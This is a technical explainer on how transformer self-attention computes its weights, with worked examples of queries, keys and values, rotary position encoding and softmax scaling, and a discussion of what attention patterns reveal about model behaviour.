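# Scaled dot-product self-attention: how it works and what attention weights reveal

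## What a transformer does and where attention fits in

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text, revises those vectors many times, and then makes a prediction from them. Attention is the operation that moves information from one place in the text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

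For each position in the text, attention computes a set of positive weights that add up to one and determine how much that position takes from itself and from each of the others. Anyone who can run the model can print these weights as a table. Whether the table shows what the model used depends on what the rest of the network does before and after the weights are applied.

### Tokens, hidden states and layers

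Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and other characters. Common words usually stay whole and rarer ones are split. For example, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776", in the model that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) study in *HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting attention. The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 for English and German together.

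Each token has its own vector, which the network learns in training and looks up when the token occurs. This vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the 2017 model added a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the first hidden state at that position. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds at one position at a given stage. It had 512 entries in the 2017 model and can have tens of thousands in large models.

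The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. The 2017 model had two stacks of six, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 layers in one stack. A layer consists of an attention part followed by a feed-forward part (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a change and adds it on. If h is the hidden state at some position when it enters the layer, then

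h′ = h + (output of attention at this position)

h″ = h′ + (output of the feed-forward network applied to h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Unrolling this through the stack shows that the hidden state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: one layer writes something into it, and a layer much further up can read it, provided nothing in between has cancelled it. (There is also a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which the equations leave out. In the now standard arrangement it acts on the copy that each part reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum.)

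The feed-forward network in a layer processes the hidden state at each position separately, using the same learned parameters at every position. Attention lets the layer use information from other positions. Each layer runs many copies of the attention operation in parallel, called heads. For each position, a head reads hidden states from a range of positions, mixes them according to its attention weights and adds the result at that position. According to Barez and colleagues, attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

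Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer stripped of all its layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Putting feed-forward layers back would allow more complex predictions, but still from a single token. A transformer therefore depends on attention for everything it does with context, from matching a verb to its subject to answering a question about a document. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and that only the attention heads read it at positions other than their own.

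An attention head determines which positions to read by comparing vectors using dot products. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the dot product of (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 5) is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. For vectors of a given length, it is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, as (1, 2) and (2, −1) are, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The vectors being compared are called queries and keys, and the head computes them from the hidden states.

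### Predicting the next token

The basic task of a language model like ChatGPT is to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The model computes these probabilities from the final layer's hidden state at the last position. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Training uses every position at once, so a text of a thousand tokens gives 999 predictions to check against the actual next tokens. If the position of the fifth token could read the sixth, the network would learn only to copy. The causal mask prevents this by allowing each position to attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the scores become weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. In a text of four tokens, the first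 position can read only itself, the second can read two positions, the third three and the fourth all four. The attention pattern is then a table of 16 cells, with a row for each reading position, and the six cells above the diagonal are zero.

Not all transformers have the mask. In the 2017 translation model, only the decoder, which produced the translation, had it. The encoder, which processed the source sentence, let every position attend to every other because the whole sentence was available from the start. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research on attention weights, has only an encoder. It is trained to fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides.

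A causal mask affects what a reader can infer from an attention pattern. In "She sat on the bank of the river," BERT's hidden state at "bank" can draw on "river" to determine which kind of bank is meant. In a model with a causal mask, the hidden state at "bank" cannot draw on "river" in any layer, because "river" comes later. Such a model can connect the two words only at "river" or a later position. The lack of attention from "bank" to "river" in a causal model is therefore no evidence about how the model interpreted "bank".

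### From word alignments to a model made of attention

Attention is older than the transformer. In 2014, neural translation systems typically used one network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and another to generate the translation from that vector. Translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. Their English-to-French system instead kept one vector for each source word. Before producing each French word, it scored all the English positions against its current state, turned the scores into weights that summed to one, and took the weighted average of the vectors.

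After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the old design scored 17.82 and the new one 26.75 on the standard BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the new design scored 21.50, still above the old design's 17.82.

Attention also produced weights that researchers could inspect. Bahdanau and colleagues drew them as a heat map, with the French words down the side, the English words along the top and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, but they left it where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", for example, the system produced "zone" while weighting "Area", then weighted the other two words in reverse order. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for the article covered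 both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun. The maps looked very much like the word alignments a bilingual person would draw by hand.

That resemblance greatly improved the reputation of attention weights, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper shows only four sentences, judged by eye, and nobody altered a weight to see whether the translation changed. The vector for each English word came from a recurrent network, which reads word by word and carries a summary along. This network had run over the sentence in both directions, so each vector already held some information from the whole sentence, especially the nearby words. A bright square at "Area" therefore meant that the system had read a summary centred on that word, not that it had used the word alone.

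Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrent network. In their transformer, the positions of a single text attend to one another, hence the "self" in self-attention, and any two positions are connected in one step, however far apart they are. The model trained faster than its rivals and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. Vaswani and colleagues write that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They support this with examples of attention heads, many of which seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

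Bahdanau's system had one table of attention weights for each sentence pair. The encoder of the 2017 transformer alone had 48, from eight heads in each of six layers, and each layer after the first read hidden states that already combined information from different tokens. By 2019, researchers were publishing opposing papers on whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

### What would count as an explanation

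Much of that dispute was about the difference between an explanation that convinces people and one that accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful even if people don't find it persuasive.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Inside the network, they found two parallel pathways, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5. The model's explanation is plausible but, if they traced the pathways correctly, unfaithful to how it computed the sum.

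Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people can only say whether an explanation looks right. By that standard, heat maps that match our idea of a good alignment are evidence of plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and that the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, as the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

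Most of those tests interfere with the model. Ablation means removing a token or a component and measuring how the output changes. For example, one can delete "Dallas" from a question about the city and check whether the answer changes, or replace one head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Barez and colleagues express the result as the share of performance lost. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when intact and 20 without a certain head, the head scores 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 for necessity. A low score is harder to interpret because another component may have compensated for the head's removal.

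Other tests act on features, which are directions in the model's hidden states that stand for recognisable properties of the text. In the simplest case, the dot product of a hidden state with a feature's direction measures how strongly the property is present. Researchers use directions rather than single neurons because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found that features for Texas were active in the computation that produced the answer, "Austin", although the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

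Steering means raising or lowering a feature inside a running model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on this prompt and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the model uses the state to reach the capital than the presence of a Texas feature alone. However, this example was selected from their successes, and they report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

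### Three questions to bring to an attention pattern

Someone looking at a head's attention weights may want to know which positions it drew from, what information it moved, and why it attended there. These questions are easy to confuse, and the weights provide much more evidence about some of them than others.

The attention pattern directly records which positions one head in one layer read from. Each position is labeled with a token, but it may also contain information from other positions that earlier layers moved there.

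Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it moves. A hidden state holds many kinds of information, and a head copies only some of it. Two heads could have identical attention patterns, with the same weight on the name "Sally", while one passes on the name itself and the other only the fact that a name stood there. Elhage and colleagues show that, in a head's arithmetic, the choice of positions to read from is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes the result.

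The attention pattern also doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) discuss a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends at a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method explained this answer by the model's attention to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues call this "not a useful explanation" because it leaves out why the heads attended to that token and not to some other.

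## How queries, keys and values produce an output

An attention head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which after training are the same for every text and every position. The head's input is a hidden state for each position, and these vary from text to text. The hidden state at position i is a row of numbers, h_i, with d_model = 512 entries in the 2017 transformer.

### One head from start to finish

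The head multiplies each hidden state by three of its matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_i = h_i W_Q

k_i = h_i W_K

v_i = h_i W_V

Every position has a query, a key and a value. A position uses its query when it attends, and any position that attends to it uses its key and value. In the 2017 model, each of these vectors has only 64 entries, so the head works with three small projections of the hidden state.

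The attention score of query position i for key position j is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. (The division keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d_k.) If the model has a causal mask, the head now sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The softmax function then turns the scores of each query position into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

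Here n is the number of tokens and exp(s) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power s. This is positive for any ordinary score and zero for minus infinity, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and W_O converts the average back to the size of a hidden state:

output at i = (a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_in v_n) W_O

The model adds this vector to the hidden state at position i.

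In practice a computer handles all positions at once. It stacks the hidden states into a matrix H with one row per token and computes Q = HW_Q, K = HW_K and V = HW_V. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation, up to the multiplication by W_O, as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The raised T means that K has its rows and columns exchanged, so the entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j. The softmax acts on each row separately. The matrices have these shapes:

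| Matrix | Shape | In the 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
| H (hidden states) | n × d_model | n × 512 |
| W_Q and W_K | d_model × d_k | 512 × 64 |
| W_V | d_model × d_v | 512 × 64 |
| Q and K | n × d_k | n × 64 |
| V | n × d_v | n × 64 |
| QKᵀ and the attention pattern | n × n | n × n |
| W_O (one head's share) | d_v × d_model | 64 × 512 |
| Output of the head | n × d_model | n × 512 |

Values may have a different length, d_v, from queries and keys, because the head never compares a value with anything.

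### A worked example

In a small attention head with d_k = 4 and d_v = 2, the third token might have the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The square root of d_k is 2, so each score is half the dot product of this query with a key.

| Key position | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
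| 3 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |

The weights come from exp(2) ≈ 7.389, exp(1) ≈ 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to about 11.107. Dividing 7.389 by 11.107 gives 0.665, and likewise for the other two. The weighted average of the values is

0.665 × (0.1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 0) ≈ (0.157, 0.490)

Position 2 supplies most of this result although position 1 has the largest weight, because the value at position 2 is much longer.

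Suppose the text has a fourth token whose key is (3, 3, 0, 1). Its dot product with the query is 10 and its score is 5. Without a mask, it would receive about 93% of the attention, and the first three positions would share the other 7%. A causal mask sets its weight to zero, so the table above doesn't change.

W_O has two rows in this example, each as long as a hidden state. The head's output is 0.157 times the first row plus 0.490 times the second. This head can only add combinations of those two rows, whatever the text. Each head in the 2017 model has 64 such rows, so its output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional space.

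### Where to look and what to write

Queries, keys and values are convenient for computers, but one can remove them from the algebra. Substituting the definitions of q_i and k_j into the score gives

s_ij = h_i W_Q W_Kᵀ h_jᵀ / √d_k = h_i W_QK h_jᵀ / √d_k

where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ is the query-key matrix. It takes two hidden states and returns a number, and it contains everything the head has learned about where to look. The same substitution on the output side gives

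output at i = a_i1 h_1 W_OV + a_i2 h_2 W_OV + … + a_in h_n W_OV

where W_OV = W_V W_O is the output-value matrix. It determines what the head writes when it attends to a given hidden state.

Both matrices are 512 × 512 in the 2017 model. W_QK has 262,144 entries, four times as many as W_Q and W_K together, so models use the two smaller matrices instead. The extra entries add no flexibility because W_QK has rank at most 64. The score can therefore depend on at most 64 independent directions of the hidden state at the query position, and at most 64 at the key position.

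The score is also bilinear, meaning that if the hidden state at the key position is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would get separately. The same holds at the query position. Kamath and colleagues use this property to split a score into pieces that belong to particular features.

For a whole text the regrouped formula is short. If A is the attention pattern, the head's output is A H W_OV. A multiplies H from the left and mixes rows, which are positions. W_OV multiplies from the right and acts on each row by itself. W_QK influences the output only through A, and W_OV has no influence on A. One could therefore give a head a completely different W_OV without changing any of its attention weights on a text. (Later layers would read different hidden states, so their weights could change.)

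Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the transformer has only attention layers and no normalisation, the second run is linear, so the contributions of individual tokens to the prediction add up.

The separation between where a head attends and what it writes limits what one head can do, and Elhage and colleagues found the resulting errors in small one-layer models without feed-forward networks. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", making "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". What it writes there depends only on "keep", so it must make both words more likely in both places, and it also promotes the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

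In a model this small, one can multiply W_OV out into a table showing how attending to each token affects the probability of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised these tables with a statistic based on their eigenvalues, which are mostly positive when attending to a token tends to raise that token's own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were largely copying the tokens they attended to. They treat this as strong evidence of copying, not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens the head attends to.

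### Why a query or key means nothing alone

W_QK determines the scores, but many different pairs of W_Q and W_K produce the same W_QK. Take any invertible d_k × d_k matrix M, replace W_Q with W_Q M, and replace W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ. The new query-key matrix is

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

which is the old one. All scores on all texts stay the same, although the queries and keys behind them are different.

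In the worked example, let M add each query's second entry to its third. The matching change to the keys subtracts each key's third entry from its second. The query (2, 1, 0, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1, 1), and the keys become (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, −3, 3, 0). The dot products are still 4, 2 and 0.

Some apparent properties of this head have nevertheless changed. The third entry of the query is no longer zero. The second and third keys used to point in somewhat similar directions, with a dot product of 3, and are now at right angles. So neither a single entry of a query nor the similarity of two keys is a reliable guide to what the head does. A plot of a head's keys partly reflects which of many equivalent versions of the head training happened to produce.

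Like the query and key matrices, the value and output matrices can change without affecting the layer's function. Replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹ W_O leaves W_OV unchanged. With d_k = 64, M has 4,096 entries to choose. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem from earlier work showing that, for attention without rotary encoding, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve a layer's function. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a W_QK, which is true for almost all parameter settings.

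Researchers sometimes rank heads by their gradients, which give the change in a model's error for a small change in each parameter. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which W_Q is multiplied by c and W_K is divided by c. The model computes exactly what it did before, but the gradient for W_Q is divided by c and the gradient for W_K is multiplied by c, which can change the ranking. Such a ranking therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of parameters the model happens to have.

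Engineers can also use this freedom to compress a model. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates a head's values and undoes the rotation in W_O, to find an equivalent version of the model that degrades less when its numbers are rounded to save memory.

### Many heads in one layer

The eight heads in each layer of the 2017 model have separate matrices. Vaswani and colleagues set d_k and d_v to 512 / 8 = 64, which keeps the total computation close to that of one head with 512-entry queries, keys and values.

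Each head produces one set of weights per query position. If processing a verb requires the grammatical number of its subject from one position and the time of the action from another, a single head has to combine both positions in one weighted average and apply the same W_OV to each. Two heads can retrieve the information separately, each with its own weights and W_OV.

In Vaswani and colleagues' description, the last step joins the eight heads' 64-entry averages into a row of 512 entries and multiplies it by a 512 × 512 matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as adding up the outputs of eight independent heads. The matrix can be split into eight blocks of 64 rows, where each block is one head's W_O. The product is then the first average times the first block, plus the second average times the second block, and so on.

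Because the layer adds the heads' outputs, two heads can write vectors that partly cancel, or they can perform the same function, so that each head looks less important than the function is. Averaging the eight attention patterns gives a table that the layer never uses, because each head combines its own pattern with its own W_OV.

Many current models depart from this layout to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) survey ways to reduce this memory use in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. Some models share or compress keys and values, some restrict each query to selected positions, and some replace attention in part of the network with a running summary. The survey compared 11 strong open-weight models in September 2026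 and found that retrieval from individually stored tokens still had a role. In grouped-query attention, one common design, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Re-expressing the shared keys therefore requires a matching change to the queries of every head in the group.

### Rotary position encoding

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula so far depends on word order. Two tokens with given hidden states get the same score whether they are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart. The 2017 model addresses this by adding position vectors to its token vectors. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) expands the resulting score into four terms, which match content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The query-key matrix is still the same at every distance.

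*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most well-known open models now use in some form. Just before taking the dot product, the head rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, without adding anything to the hidden states.

Suppose a head has d_k = 2 and rotates queries and keys by 30 degrees per position, and that the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. A query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 turns by 90, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the dot product is also 0.5, because the angle between the two vectors depends only on the distance between their positions.

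Real heads have more than two dimensions, so the method divides the entries into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. Pair r turns by

θ_r = 10000^(−2(r−1)/d_k)

radians per position. With d_k = 64 there are 32 pairs. The first turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with every token. The last needs several thousand tokens to turn that far. If R_m is the matrix that applies m steps of all these rotations, the score becomes

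s_ij = h_i W_Q R_(i−j) W_Kᵀ h_jᵀ / √d_k

O'Desky notes that a head with rotary encoding has a different query-key matrix for each distance between positions. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ describes only the case where a position attends to itself. The head does not rotate values, so W_OV is the same at every distance.

Su and colleagues argued that the method makes scores fade with distance, which would suit language because distant words are usually less related. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show that scores don't always fade. They do if the query and key start out pointing the same way. If the key in the two-dimensional example instead starts 60 degrees ahead of the query, the dot product is 0.5 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 1 at distance two and 0.87 at distance three, so the head favours the token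 two places back. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to re-express queries and keys. The rotation is now between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M and M⁻¹ cancel only if M R_m = R_m M for every m. The change in the worked example fails this test because it mixes the second and third entries, which belong to pairs that rotate at different speeds. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, M can only rotate each pair by a fixed angle and rescale it. For d_k = 64, that leaves 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Some recent models, including those in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), also normalise the length of every query and key before the dot product,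 so rescaling some pairs more than others no longer cancels either.

With the pairs fixed in this way, we can ask which of them a head relies on. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. The slow pairs were much longer in both the queries and the keys at every layer, so they had the most influence on the scores. Both measurements are needed because rescaling can shift length from the queries to the keys, but it can't change the product of the two lengths.

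The exceptions were heads that attend by position. One head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the previous token, whatever that token is. This head depends on the fastest pairs, which makes sense because a fast pair falls out of alignment within a token or two. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without any position encoding cannot produce this pattern. Another head combines the two kinds of matching. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text.

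Slow pairs are better suited to matching content, but over 128,000 tokens even the slowest pair at the standard setting completes about two full rotations, which can spoil a match based only on content. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model in which the slowest pairs did not rotate. On text from Wikipedia, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.859 with no rotation, 4.463 with all pairs rotating, 4.441 with the fastest three quarters rotating and 4.530 with only the fastest quarter rotating. The gain from stopping the slowest quarter is small, and it almost disappeared on a second dataset (6.442 against 6.443). These tests used texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, and Barbero and colleagues expected more benefit on longer ones. Google has since adopted a version of the idea. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models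 for Long-Context Retrieval*, Gemma 4 uses only a quarter of the rotation speeds, in effect the faster ones.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) uses the query-key matrices to estimate how much position can matter to a head, without running the model on any text. It compares the matrix at distance zero with the matrices at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averages the squared size of the difference relative to the first matrix. The result is the same for every equivalent choice of W_Q and W_K. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the value was low for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Its rank correlation with a behavioural test for such heads ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Many heads with low values are not induction heads, and a head with a high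 value may still ignore position on a particular text.

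## Softmax and the square-root scaling

Self-attention turns the dot product of a query and a key into an attention weight by dividing it by √d_k and then applying softmax. These two steps determine how widely a head spreads its attention and how easily training can change where it attends.

### From scores to weights

For a given query position, softmax divides exp(s_ij) by the same total for every key, so the total drops out of the ratio of two weights:

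a_ij / a_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)

A key that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.72 times the other's weight, and a key that scores 8 higher gets 2,981 times as much. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to each of the scores 2, 1 and 0 in the worked example would not change the weights.

Multiplying all the scores by a number does change the weights, because it multiplies the differences between scores. A large multiplier puts nearly all the attention on the position with the highest score. If the three scores were eight times as large (16, 8 and 0), the first position would get 0.9997 of the attention. A multiplier close to zero makes the weights nearly equal, so each of the three positions would get about a third.

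### The variance argument

Vaswani and colleagues explain the square root in a footnote. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, which is roughly the situation before training. Their dot product is

q · k = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 + … + q_d k_d

with d = d_k terms. The mean of each term is the product of two means, 0 × 0 = 0. Its variance is the mean of q_r² times the mean of k_r², which is 1 × 1 = 1. The variances of independent terms add up, so the dot product has variance d_k and standard deviation √d_k. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1 for a head of any size.

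For d_k = 64, the standard deviation of the dot products is 8. If two keys' dot products with a query differ by one standard deviation, their unscaled scores differ by 8 and their weights are in the ratio 2,981 to 1. Dividing the scores by √d_k reduces the difference to 1 and the ratio to 2.72 to 1. Without scaling, an untrained head would put almost all its attention on whichever key happened to score highest.

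This is a problem because training relies on gradients, and those for W_Q and W_K have to pass through the softmax. Write the weight of one key as a = e^s / (e^s + C), where C is the total for the other keys. Its derivative is

da/ds = e^s C / (e^s + C)² = a(1 − a)

This is at most 0.25, when a is one half, and falls towards zero as a approaches 0 or 1. If the two keys above are the only ones, their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003 without scaling, and the derivative is about 0.0003. With scaling, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the derivative is 0.197. Scaling also makes the score eight times less sensitive to the dot product, so the derivative with respect to the dot product is 0.025, still about 73 times the unscaled one. In the unscaled case the softmax has saturated, which means that a small change to the scores hardly affects the weights. The gradient available for training is therefore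 very small, even if the head is attending to the wrong key and the error is large.

Vaswani and colleagues started from an earlier finding that additive attention, which computes each score with a small feed-forward network, outperformed unscaled dot products when d_k was large. They only "suspect" that saturation caused the gap, though the variance calculation is exact under its assumptions.

### What happens once training starts

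The independence assumption stops holding during training, because queries come to resemble the keys they should match. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, point out that the dot product then grows in proportion to d_k rather than √d_k. If the products q_r k_r average 0.5 for a matching pair, the dot product is about 32 in a head with 64 entries and 128 in a head with 256. Dividing by √d_k leaves scores of 4 and 8, so attention is sharper in the larger head. Dividing by d_k gives 0.5 in both heads.

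"Tensor Programs V" proposes dividing by d_k instead of √d_k, as part of a scheme for tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reusing them on a large one. In transformers set up the usual way, a single training step changed the attention scores by an amount that grew with the model's width. Under the scheme, the change stayed bounded. The paper also reports tuning a 40-million-parameter model and using its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. But the scheme also changes the initial weights and learning rates of different layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of 1/d_k.

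*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) derives the same factor by considering the worst case. If no entry of a query or key exceeds a fixed size, their dot product grows at most in proportion to d_k, so dividing by d_k keeps the scores within a fixed range.

Neither factor restricts what a head can compute. Dividing W_Q by 8 instead of dividing the scores by 8 gives the same attention weights on every text. *QK-Clip*, a post by the developers of a method discussed below, omits the factor from its attention formula.

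The two versions train differently, however. The gradient for the smaller W_Q is eight times as large. Adam, a widely used optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates), takes steps whose size depends little on the gradient's size, so a typical step changes the smaller matrix eight times as much relative to its size. The square root therefore affects where training starts and how fast the scores change, but W_Q and W_K can still grow later until the softmax saturates.

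### Keeping scores from growing

*QUEST* (2026) describes how such growth can reinforce itself. If attending to a certain token reduces the error, training may lengthen that token's key. A longer key raises the score of every query that points in a similar direction, which can in turn lead training to lengthen those queries. The scores can then grow until nearly all the attention falls on a few tokens. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) ("logits" are the scores before softmax) lists a decade of work on this and similar instabilities.

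*Kimi K2* (2025), which describes an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, reports the problem when training with Muon, an optimiser that helps models learn more from each token than the standard AdamW does. In a trial run with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. A lead of 20 over another score is enough to make a weight nearly 500 million times larger. Scores above 1,000 usually led to sudden jumps in the training error and sometimes to complete training failure.

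QK-Clip limits attention scores by rescaling the weights of individual heads. After each update, it finds S, the head's largest score on the current batch of text. If S is above 100, it multiplies both W_Q and W_K by √(100/S). For S = 400, this halves each matrix, which divides the scores by four. Kimi K2 shares part of each key between heads, so the rule there leaves that part alone and shrinks the matching part of the query more. Only a few heads had exploding scores. In the full run of 15.5 trillion tokens, the largest scores soon reached 100, stayed there, and came down after about 30% of training without any change to the limit. The error never jumped. A limit of 100 is far above the level at which softmax saturates, so QK-Clip prevents runaway growth but still allows a head to put practically all its attention on one key.

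Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, changes the formula. The head divides each query and key by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies the entries by learned numbers called gains. If all gains are 1, every query and key has length √d_k, and the score after division by √d_k lies between −√d_k and √d_k, or between −8 and 8 for d_k = 64. The gains can still grow, but as *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) puts it, the scale is now "under explicit parametric control" and no longer depends on the length of the input.

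There is good evidence that QK-norm stabilises training, though much of it comes from developers' accounts of their own runs. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), on a model that makes predictions from tables, reports that without QK-norm, the attention scale grew before abrupt rises in the gradient and the error. With QK-norm, the gains kept growing in one layer, but the error stayed nearly constant.

The effect of normalisation also depends on which numbers the model normalises together. Ai2's OLMo 3 normalises the queries of all heads in a layer as one long vector, which limits their combined size but lets one head's queries grow if the others shrink. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that scores kept growing with this method when Muon was the optimiser. Normalising each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, stopped the growth.

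Kimi K2's developers ruled out QK-norm because their model stores keys in a compressed form and doesn't rebuild them in full when it generates text. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found a way to use QK-norm with compressed keys. In 400-million-parameter models, this method kept the largest scores lower than QK-Clip did, but it is unknown whether it would do so in a model over a thousand times larger.

One drawback of QK-norm, according to *QUEST*, is that it gives all tokens the same sharpness. In ordinary attention, a longer query increases the differences between its scores, so one position can attend narrowly and another broadly even if their queries point the same way. QK-norm prevents this. It also complicates the algebra of the previous section, because the score now depends on the lengths of the whole query and key. Splitting a score into a sum of parts is exact only if one treats those lengths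 as fixed.

### More keys, smaller weights

None of these methods takes account of how many keys there are. Suppose one key leads each of the other n − 1 keys by L. Its weight is

a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−L))

If one key's score leads the others by 4, and the others are all equal, its softmax weight is 0.35 among 101 keys and 0.005 among 10,001. For a weight of 0.5, the lead must be 4.6 among 101 keys, 9.2 among 10,001, and 13.8 among a million. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of keys.

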